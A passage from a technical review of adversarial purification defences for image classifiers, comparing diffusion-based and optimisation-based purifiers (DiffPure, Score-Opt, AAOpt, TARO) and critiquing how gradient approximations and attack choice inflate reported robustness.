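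Similar accuracy under all three norms would be an advantage over adversarial training, which protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Li, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *ADBM*, tested adversarially trained networks with the same three budgets. The best was 70.7% accurate under the ℓ∞ attack it was trained to resist, but 29.0% under ℓ2 and 8.5% under ℓ1.

### A fixed purifier and an approximate gradient

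The case for determinism rests largely on *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), in which Liu, Liu and colleagues attacked purifiers that add noise to an image and then remove it with a diffusion model. One purifier's accuracy was 47.3% when the attacker averaged gradients over ten random draws, but 16.8% when the attacker knew the exact draws that the defence would use. A leaked seed would give an attacker that knowledge. Hoang and colleagues infer that a purifier is effective only if it also withstands an attacker who can predict its randomness. PurSAMERE meets that condition by design, and testing it does not require EOT.

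Liu and colleagues themselves view randomness more favourably. They computed a perturbation against 128 known sets of draws at once, and it raised the classifier's loss much less than one computed against a single known set. They argue that no single direction works well for every draw, so secret randomness gives real protection, and they recommend improving both the randomness and the purification. But an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may be able to keep trying until the defence fails on one of the draws.

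Fixing the noise makes an accuracy figure repeatable, but it can still be too high. Hoang and colleagues describe the result of a deterministic attack as a reliable lower bound on robust accuracy, which would be true only of the best possible attack. Their attack uses BPDA with the identity in place of the purifier's gradient. They compensate with more steps, but more steps cannot correct a gradient that is wrong in the same way every time. Accuracy at 8/255 was 69.1% after 20 steps and 67.9% after 200, a difference within sampling error.

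Wesego and Rooshenas explain what the identity approximation leaves out. If a purifier takes plain gradient steps x − η∇R(x), each step has derivative I − ηH, where I is the identity and H is the matrix of second derivatives of R. The derivative of the whole purifier is the product of these factors over all its steps. Suppose the curvature shrinks any displacement in one direction by 2% per step and stretches displacements in another by 2%. After 232 steps, the first displacement has shrunk to less than 1% of its original size, while the second has grown about 99-fold, unless the projection stops it. The attacker should push in the second direction, but the identity approximation gives both directions equal weight.

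Other purifiers have lost much of their measured accuracy when attacked with exact gradients instead of approximate ones. Yoon and colleagues reported 86.1% clean accuracy and 69.7% under BPDA for their purifier, and exact gradients cut the BPDA figure by 36 points. Li and colleagues found a similar drop for DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, from 81.4% under BPDA to 45.8% under exact gradients with EOT. At a radius of 3, PurSAMERE's clean accuracy of 85.7% and BPDA accuracy of 69.1% almost match Yoon and colleagues' figures. PurSAMERE is a different purifier and may lose less under exact gradients, but its BPDA results can't show whether it does.

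They also make its lead over other purifiers hard to interpret. Hoang and colleagues compare their 69.1% with 39.2% for the best diffusion purifier in Liu and colleagues' deterministic tests, and their average of 66.2% with 53.5% for Li and colleagues' purifier. The tables label all of these attacks BPDA, but both of the other groups used exact gradients, so the other purifiers were tested against a stronger kind of attack.

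An attack using exact gradients is possible in principle against PurSAMERE, because all its steps, including the projections, have a derivative almost everywhere. The tester must keep the second derivatives, which standard software discards by default, as Wesego and Rooshenas warn. Storing all the intermediate results also takes a lot of memory. Li and colleagues reduced this for diffusion purifiers by storing only some results and recomputing the rest, and *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) provides another method for iterative purifiers. If the exact gradients vanish or explode over 232 updates, the tester can still use SPSA, which compares the losses of slightly different images. PurSAMERE's determinism helps because, with fixed noise, any difference in loss comes only from the difference between the images.

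## Descending towards a diffusion model's estimate: TARO and its baselines

Unlike PurSAMERE, most purifiers built on diffusion models do not confine the image to a small ball. The earliest add heavy noise to the image and have the model generate a clean picture from it, without any search. From 2023, several groups returned to gradient descent on the input, using the diffusion model to supply the loss. Wesego and Rooshenas released one of these optimisers, TARO, in May 2026 and compared it with diffusion denoisers on the same CIFAR-10 classifier. TARO's accuracy was 88% under one adaptive attack and 71% under another, so measured robustness depends as much on the attack as on the purifier.

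### Adding noise and taking it away

A diffusion model has a fixed forward process, which adds Gaussian noise to an image in many small steps, and a learned reverse process, which removes the noise. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and runs the whole reverse process. DiffPure, which Weili Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, starts from the received image and runs only a fraction of the forward process, often a tenth. It then runs the reverse process from that point and passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

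Too little noise leaves the perturbation in place, and too much erases what the image shows. A theorem in the DiffPure paper states that clean and attacked images become harder to tell apart as more noise is added to both. *NADD* points out that the theorem doesn't guarantee that the denoised image belongs to the original class.

The noise from a tenth of the forward process doesn't fully hide an attack, even though the usual schedule adds about 40 grey levels to each value, five times an attack budget of 8/255. A perturbation that changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of 1.74, while the noise typically moves the image by only 0.16 in any single direction. The perturbation is therefore about eleven times as large as the noise along its own direction, and the denoiser can preserve part of it. This fits Liu and Wei's measurements, in which a fifth or more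 of a perturbation survived purification.

Guided diffusion purification, which Jinyi Wang and colleagues proposed in the same year, adds a term to the reverse steps to pull the picture back towards the received image. This lets the purifier use more noise without losing the content, but it can also restore some of the perturbation. The guidance acts at test time, unlike that of the 2018 guided denoisers, which was used during training. Other versions steer with a classifier's prediction, which *NADD* describes as risky. If an attack has misled the classifier, the guidance pushes the image further into the wrong class, much as the anti-adversary layer does.

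### What better gradients did to the denoisers

The DiffPure paper reported 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The purifier runs a large network many times per image, and ordinary backpropagation through those runs needs more memory than most graphics cards have. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation, without storing the intermediate steps. The method is exact in theory, but its accuracy in practice depends on the numerical solver.

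*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) gave the attacker a shortened reverse process, which removes the same total noise in fewer steps. Backpropagation through this "surrogate process" fits in memory, and the attacker then tests the resulting perturbations on the full defence. All accuracies below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Purifier | Attack | Robust accuracy |
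|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | BPDA | 81.45% |
| DiffPure | PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| DiffPure | AutoAttack, direct gradients | 63.60% |
| DiffPure | PGD with EOT, direct gradients | 46.84% |
| Guided diffusion | BPDA | 75.59% |
| Guided diffusion | PGD with EOT, direct gradients | 24.06% |

Guided diffusion scored six points below DiffPure under BPDA and about half as high under the strongest attack. PGD with EOT was a much stronger attack here than AutoAttack, so Lee and Kim recommend it for testing diffusion purifiers.

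Other groups found similar weaknesses. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, computed exact gradients and lowered DiffPure's accuracy from 71.29% to 44.53%. Yeh and colleagues strengthened AutoAttack by calling the adjoint method several times along the path. Lee and Kim also tested SODEF, a defence that doesn't use a diffusion model. Its underlying classifier scored 53.69%. SODEF appeared to raise that score by four points against attacks using adjoint gradients, but lowered it by more than four against attacks using full gradients.

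### Moving the image itself

Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, treat purification as inference about an unknown clean image x, given the received image z. By Bayes' rule, the probability of x is proportional to p(x), how natural x looks, times p(z | x), how likely an attack is to turn x into z. A diffusion model supplies the first factor through the loss

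E‖D(x + σε) − x‖²

where D is the denoiser, ε is random noise and σ is a noise level drawn afresh for each step. Apart from scaling, this is the reconstruction error that PurSAMERE minimises.

The second factor is harder because the defender doesn't know the attack. Zhang and colleagues first left it out. With enough steps, both clean and robust accuracy then fell, because the image drifted towards a density peak and lost its content. A penalty on the distance ‖x − z‖² kept clean accuracy high but greatly reduced robust accuracy. Their final version compares the two images only after denoising both:

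‖D(x + σε₁) − x‖² + ‖D(x + σε₁) − D(z + σε₂)‖²

The purified image may therefore differ from the received one in details that the denoiser removes anyway.

The method, Score-Opt, has two forms. Score-Opt-O takes plain gradient steps on the image. Score-Opt-N adds noise, takes gradient steps on the noisy copy and then denoises it in a single pass. Neither form has a purification budget or a projection. Score-Opt needs about five steps, while Zhang and colleagues say sequential diffusion purifiers need nearly 100, each taking about half as much compute.

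Chen and colleagues do set a hard budget. Their likelihood maximisation takes gradient steps on the error that the diffusion model makes when it predicts the added noise:

minimise E‖ε̂(x̂ₜ, t) − ε‖², with every value of x̂ within 8/255 of the received image

Here x̂ₜ is the candidate image with noise ε added, and ε̂ is the model's estimate of that noise. The method clips the image back into the budget after each of five steps, so it is projected gradient purification in the full sense. Score-Opt, AAOpt and TARO skip this projection.

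The limit is meant to stop the image from crossing into another class. In a trial on 100 images, accuracy rose then fell as Chen and colleagues enlarged the budget. With a WRN-70-16, a larger version of the classifier in the tables below, likelihood maximisation scored 87.89% on clean images and 71.68% under AutoAttack with BPDA gradients. Robust accuracy rose to 75.67% when they also used the diffusion model as the classifier, choosing the class that best explained the purified image.

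Both groups checked whether approximate gradients had made their attacks too weak, but they could compute exact gradients only for single-step purifiers. For Score-Opt, the exact and approximate ℓ∞ attacks each succeeded on 261 of 512 images. For the combined defence of Chen and colleagues, accuracy was 69.53% with exact gradients and 69.92% with BPDA. These results are reassuring for one step, but they don't measure how gradient errors can build up over five or twenty steps.

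Score-Opt also adds almost no accuracy to a classifier that is already robust. An adversarially trained WRN-70-16 scored 72.46% under PGD by itself and 72.57% with Score-Opt in front of it.

Wesego and Rooshenas (2025), in *Adversary Aware Optimization for Robust Defense*, tackle the missing factor p(z | x) directly. Their method, AAOpt, trains a second diffusion network on perturbations taken from real attacks, and minimises

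−log p(x) − λ · log p_pert(x − z)

A candidate image scores well if it looks natural and its difference from the received image looks like an attack. A squared distance penalises a change of eight grey levels equally whatever its pattern, whereas the learned term can allow such a change throughout the image if it has the texture of an attack. However, the defender has to generate attacks for training, and the defence may depend on which attacks are used.

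### TARO's two-scale target

A denoiser working at a low noise level keeps the details of an image, along with part of the perturbation. At a high noise level it removes more of the perturbation but blurs the details. Score-Opt and AAOpt use a single noise level in each update. TARO uses two or three at once, and needs no training on attacks. Each round of the two-scale version, TARO-2, goes as follows:

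1. Choose a base noise level t from a schedule. The fine level is t and the coarse level is √(2t), so t = 0.02 gives 0.02 and 0.2.
2. Add fresh noise to the current image at each level and denoise both copies, which gives a fine estimate u_f and a coarse estimate u_c.
3. Combine them into a target, u_c + γ(u_f − u_c), where the guidance strength γ is usually 1.4.
4. Take a gradient step on the squared distance between the current image and the target.

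At γ = 1, the target is the fine estimate. When γ is above 1, the target lies beyond the fine estimate, on the side away from the coarse one. Two invented pixels illustrate the effect, one on a thin bright line and the other in a plain background.

| Grey level | Bright line | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 180 | 100 |
| Received image | 172 | 108 |
| Fine estimate | 174 | 103 |
| Coarse estimate | 160 | 101 |
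| Target at γ = 1.4 | 160 + 1.4 × 14 = 179.6 | 101 + 1.4 × 2 = 103.8 |

On the line, both denoisers make the pixel too dark, the coarse one more so, and extrapolating from the coarse estimate past the fine one nearly restores the clean value. In the background, the fine estimate still contains part of the attack. Extrapolating enlarges that part and leaves the target further from the clean value than either estimate. If b_f and b_c are the average errors of the fine and coarse estimates, the target's average error is b_c + γ(b_f − b_c). The best γ therefore depends on how much of the error is blur and how much is surviving perturbation.

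The image moves towards the target gradually. If the optimiser is plain gradient descent with the published learning rate of 0.02, each step closes 4% of the gap, and the first step moves the background pixel from 108 to about 107.8. If the target stayed fixed, 20 steps would close 56% of the gap and leave the pixel near 105.7, but the target shifts as the image changes.

Wesego and Rooshenas varied γ on CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10 classifier. For the last column, they also added a "consistency" penalty on the difference between the fine and coarse estimates.

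| γ | Clean | PGD with EOT, ℓ∞ 8/255 | PGD with EOT, ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ2 0.5, with consistency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 82.28% | 73.56% | 57.48% | 75.51% |
| 1.0 | 91.46% | 85.93% | 63.40% | 85.28% |
| 1.5 | 93.09% | 87.04% | 69.33% | 89.05% |
| 2.0 | 92.96% | 79.68% | 72.91% | 86.39% |
| 3.0 | 91.46% | 55.79% | 66.27% | 74.86% |

Raising γ from 1 to 1.5, which extrapolates past the fine estimate, gained only about one point under the ℓ∞ attack. Most of the benefit came from moving far enough from the coarse estimate. At γ = 3, the extrapolation was clearly harmful.

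TARO-3 adds a middle noise level. TARO-2-AA keeps AAOpt's learned model of perturbations and replaces its single-scale image term with TARO's. A five-step run of TARO-2 on 128 small images took 1.38 seconds on an A100 graphics card, compared with 1.16 for Score-Opt-O. The main tests used 20 steps and 20 runs per image, so labelling one image took 800 passes through the denoiser.

### Three attacks and three rankings

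The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with residual attack success in brackets. The classifier is a WRN-28-10, whose robust accuracy is 0% without a purifier. The PGD results for guided diffusion from 2022 come from Lee and Kim, and the others come from Wesego and Rooshenas, who took some of the older rows from earlier papers. The 2025 guided diffusion purifier is by Guang Lin and colleagues.

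| Purifier | BPDA with EOT | PGD with EOT | AutoAttack with EOT, full path |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.40% (8.6%) | 51.25% (43.9%) | – |
| Guided diffusion, 2022 | 79.83% (14.6%) | 24.06% | – |
| Guided diffusion, 2025 | – | 64.06% (29.2%) | – |
| Score-Opt-O | 81.36% (9.8%) | 64.96% (28.8%) | 74.22% (17.4%) |
| Score-Opt-N | 90.07% (4.1%) | 65.62% (30.5%) | – |
| AAOpt | 91.36% (0.8%) | 85.12% (7.0%) | 85.54% (4.0%) |
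| TARO-2 | 88.90% (1.9%) | 88.27% (5.5%) | 71.09% (21.6%) |
| TARO-2-AA | 92.49% (0.4%) | 86.91% (6.2%) | 87.50% (3.9%) |

The attacks differ in how they compute the purifier's gradient. BPDA uses a stand-in for the whole purifier, the PGD attack on the optimisers approximates their loop with a single step, and the attack in the last column differentiates through the entire loop.

This can matter a lot. Score-Opt-N beat TARO-2 by a point under BPDA but trailed it by almost 23 points under PGD. Zhang and colleagues had reported nearly the same figures for their own method, 90.59% under BPDA and 67.68% under PGD, so a careless re-run by a competing group doesn't explain the drop. Score-Opt-N ends with a one-pass denoiser, so a one-step approximation probably captures it well and gives the attacker a useful gradient.

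TARO-2's accuracy hardly changed between BPDA and PGD, but fell 17 points when the attack followed the full path. It went from leading Score-Opt-O by 23 points to trailing it by three. One step is evidently a poor approximation of TARO-2's 20-step loop.

Score-Opt-O rose instead, from 64.96% under PGD to 74.22% in the full-path test, which Wesego and Rooshenas present as the stricter one. Full-path gradients should help the attacker, but that test also replaced PGD with AutoAttack, which was much weaker against DiffPure in Lee and Kim's experiments. The tables don't include PGD with EOT along the full path, which would combine the better gradient with the stronger attack. Until someone runs it, 71.09% is best read as an upper bound for TARO-2.

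The ℓ2 results give another reason to distrust TARO-2's 88.27%. Under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, its accuracy was 69.21%. DiffPure, both forms of Score-Opt and AAOpt all did better under the ℓ2 attack than under the ℓ∞ one, as expected, since a full-budget ℓ∞ perturbation can be more than three times as long. Wesego and Rooshenas suggest that TARO has more trouble correcting smoother, more widely spread distortions. But an ℓ2 perturbation of 0.5 spread evenly over the image changes each value by only 2.3 grey levels, and the ℓ∞ budget allows eight. Unless the successful ℓ2 perturbations were concentrated on a few values, many of them should also have been within the ℓ∞ budget, and the ℓ∞ attack failed to find them.

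The consistency penalty raised TARO-2's ℓ2 accuracy to 88.99%, and AAOpt's learned term raised it to 88.19%. Both results depend on the one-step approximation. Only the version with the learned term also went through the full-path test, and its accuracy did not drop.

Small samples also make the comparison less certain. The full-path test used 128 images because it requires a lot of computation. TARO-2 got 91 of them right and Score-Opt-O got 95, a gap of about three percentage points, while the sampling error on each figure is about eight points either way. TARO-2-AA and AAOpt differ by two or three images, but TARO-2-AA and TARO-2 differ by 21, too many to attribute to chance. Most of the other tests used 512 images per trial, which gives a sampling error of about three points at accuracies near 88%.

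Some rows in such tables aren't comparable at all. In the paper's WRN-70-16 results, the 71.68% for likelihood maximisation is listed under PGD with EOT, but Chen and colleagues measured it under AutoAttack with BPDA. In the BPDA table, ADBM, the diffusion purifier of Li and colleagues, has 70.51%, eleven points below DiffPure, but Li and colleagues found ADBM 4.4 points better than DiffPure on average under their own adaptive attacks.

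A purifier's security is best judged by its lowest credible score. On that basis, Score-Opt at about 65% and the 2025 guided diffusion purifier at 64% are level, and TARO-2, at 71% or below, may be slightly better than both. AAOpt and TARO-2-AA are clearly ahead at 85–87%, though their designers ran all of those tests. Their advantage may also depend on the data. On Imagenette, a set of larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, AAOpt scored 66.4% under PGD, behind Score-Opt-O at 69.5% and TARO-2 at 72.3%.

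### Gradients lost inside the loop

An exact attack on a purifier that descends a loss needs second derivatives. PyTorch, the software most researchers use, discards these by default. The purifier still works without them, but the attack then treats each update as adding a constant to z, and the derivative of z + constant is the identity.

For plain gradient steps, an attack of this kind is just BPDA with the identity as its substitute, even though it appears to go through the complete defence. Averaging over random draws doesn't fix the problem, because every gradient in the average is missing the same term.

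Wesego and Rooshenas found this fault in the evaluation of CLIPure, a 2025 defence that purifies by optimisation using CLIP. The reported accuracies of its two versions on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255 were 91.1% and 88.0%, but both fell to 0.0% when the missing derivatives were restored. All of the reported robustness came from a default setting in the software. Wesego and Rooshenas conclude that a test without these derivatives cannot support a claim of robustness, but they do not conclude that every purifier of this type must fail.

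TARO needs care for a related reason. It treats its target as fixed when it takes a step, which saves computation. For a plain gradient step with learning rate η, the derivative an attacker needs is

(1 − 2η) · I + 2η · J

where J describes how the target changes with the image. If the attack code also treats the target as fixed, J disappears and only a scaled identity remains. Wesego and Rooshenas state that the target is fixed only for the purifier's own update. As a check, they removed this feature, and accuracy under PGD changed little, from 88.27% to 86.51% for TARO-2 and from 88.57% to 87.13% for TARO-3.

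That check has two weaknesses. Removing the feature adds J to the purifier's steps, so the check attacked a different defence. The check also kept the one-step approximation. The full-path test is stronger evidence, and it distinguishes plain TARO-2, which lost 17 points, from the version with a learned model of perturbations.

### Smooth perturbations

DiffBreak, an attack that Andre Kassis, Urs Hengartner and Yaoliang Yu published in 2025, makes smooth, low-frequency changes to an image. It does this because moderate noise hides fine detail but leaves large shapes visible, and the denoiser preserves what remains visible. DiffBreak limits LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look to people, instead of limiting the change to each pixel, so its results aren't directly comparable with those at 8/255.

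In the tests by Wesego and Rooshenas, the attack reduced both DiffPure and a purifier that denoises in one pass to 0.0%. AAOpt scored 85.41% and TARO-2-AA 90.10%. Each trial had only 64 images, and AAOpt's results varied by more than four points between trials. The table omits plain TARO-2, so we can't tell from it what TARO's two scales achieve without a learned model of perturbations. AAOpt's score suggests that the two scales aren't necessary for resisting this attack. The learned model was trained on ordinary attack perturbations, so its success against smooth ones is some evidence that it generalises beyond its training data.

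Perturbations that DiffBreak computed against DiffPure also failed to transfer to the optimisers. AAOpt classified 93.2% of the perturbed images correctly, and TARO-2-AA classified 94.7% correctly.

### One attack for many purifiers

Transfer between purifiers worked far better in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026), which computed perturbations on one diffusion purifier and tested them unchanged on eight other purifiers. The attacker never saw or queried the target purifier. The surrogate was a small diffusion model with three denoising steps. The attack was plain PGD with EOT, using 40 steps, five noise draws per step and a budget of only 4/255. The test used 500 ImageNet-style photographs that every system had already classified correctly.

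The table gives the share of attacked images that each system misclassified.

| Purifier | PGD on the bare classifier | BPDA with EOT | PGD with EOT through the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging filter | 31.4% | 77.6% | 94.2% |
| JPEG compression | 19.4% | 54.2% | 82.2% |
| DiffPure | 6.0% | 15.8% | 63.6% |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0% | 15.8% | 58.0% |
| DCDefense | 6.0% | 22.6% | 69.6% |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8% | 48.6% | 80.8% |
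| SSNI | 6.2% | 64.0% | 91.2% |

(The last five are diffusion purifiers. The eighth target, a Gaussian filter, failed on 96.2% through the surrogate.)

The published average of 80.4% includes the classifier without a purifier. The average over the eight purifiers alone is 79.5%. DiffPure looked excellent against an oblivious attacker, with an error rate of 6.0%. Most of those errors would have occurred without an attack, because DiffPure's random noise caused mistakes on 4.8% of the clean images. Against an attacker who knew only that some purifier was in place, DiffPure failed on almost two thirds of the images.

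The choice of surrogate was critical. Perturbations computed through an averaging filter fooled DiffPure on only 7.4% of images. Wang and colleagues explain this with maps of where each purifier's output still responds to small changes in its input. A weak filter leaves many of these sensitive areas, but a stronger purifier suppresses most of them. A diffusion surrogate leaves fewer, and those tend to stay sensitive in other purifiers too.

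The same maps suggest why BPDA does poorly against diffusion purifiers. Filters and JPEG compression return a clean image almost unchanged, so the identity function approximates them fairly well. Diffusion purifiers, however, change much of a clean image. They also seldom reverse a perturbation, and more often smooth it into a steady change that no longer depends on the attack's details.

The attacker did have access to the ResNet-50 classifier behind every purifier, which was a large advantage. The results therefore apply to a defender who puts a private purifier in front of a public classifier, a common arrangement because purification needs no retraining. The eight targets did not include Score-Opt, likelihood maximisation, AAOpt or TARO. All four use the same kind of denoiser as the surrogate, which gives an attacker an obvious starting point, but the failed DiffBreak transfers suggest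 that at least AAOpt and TARO-2-AA respond to perturbations differently from DiffPure.
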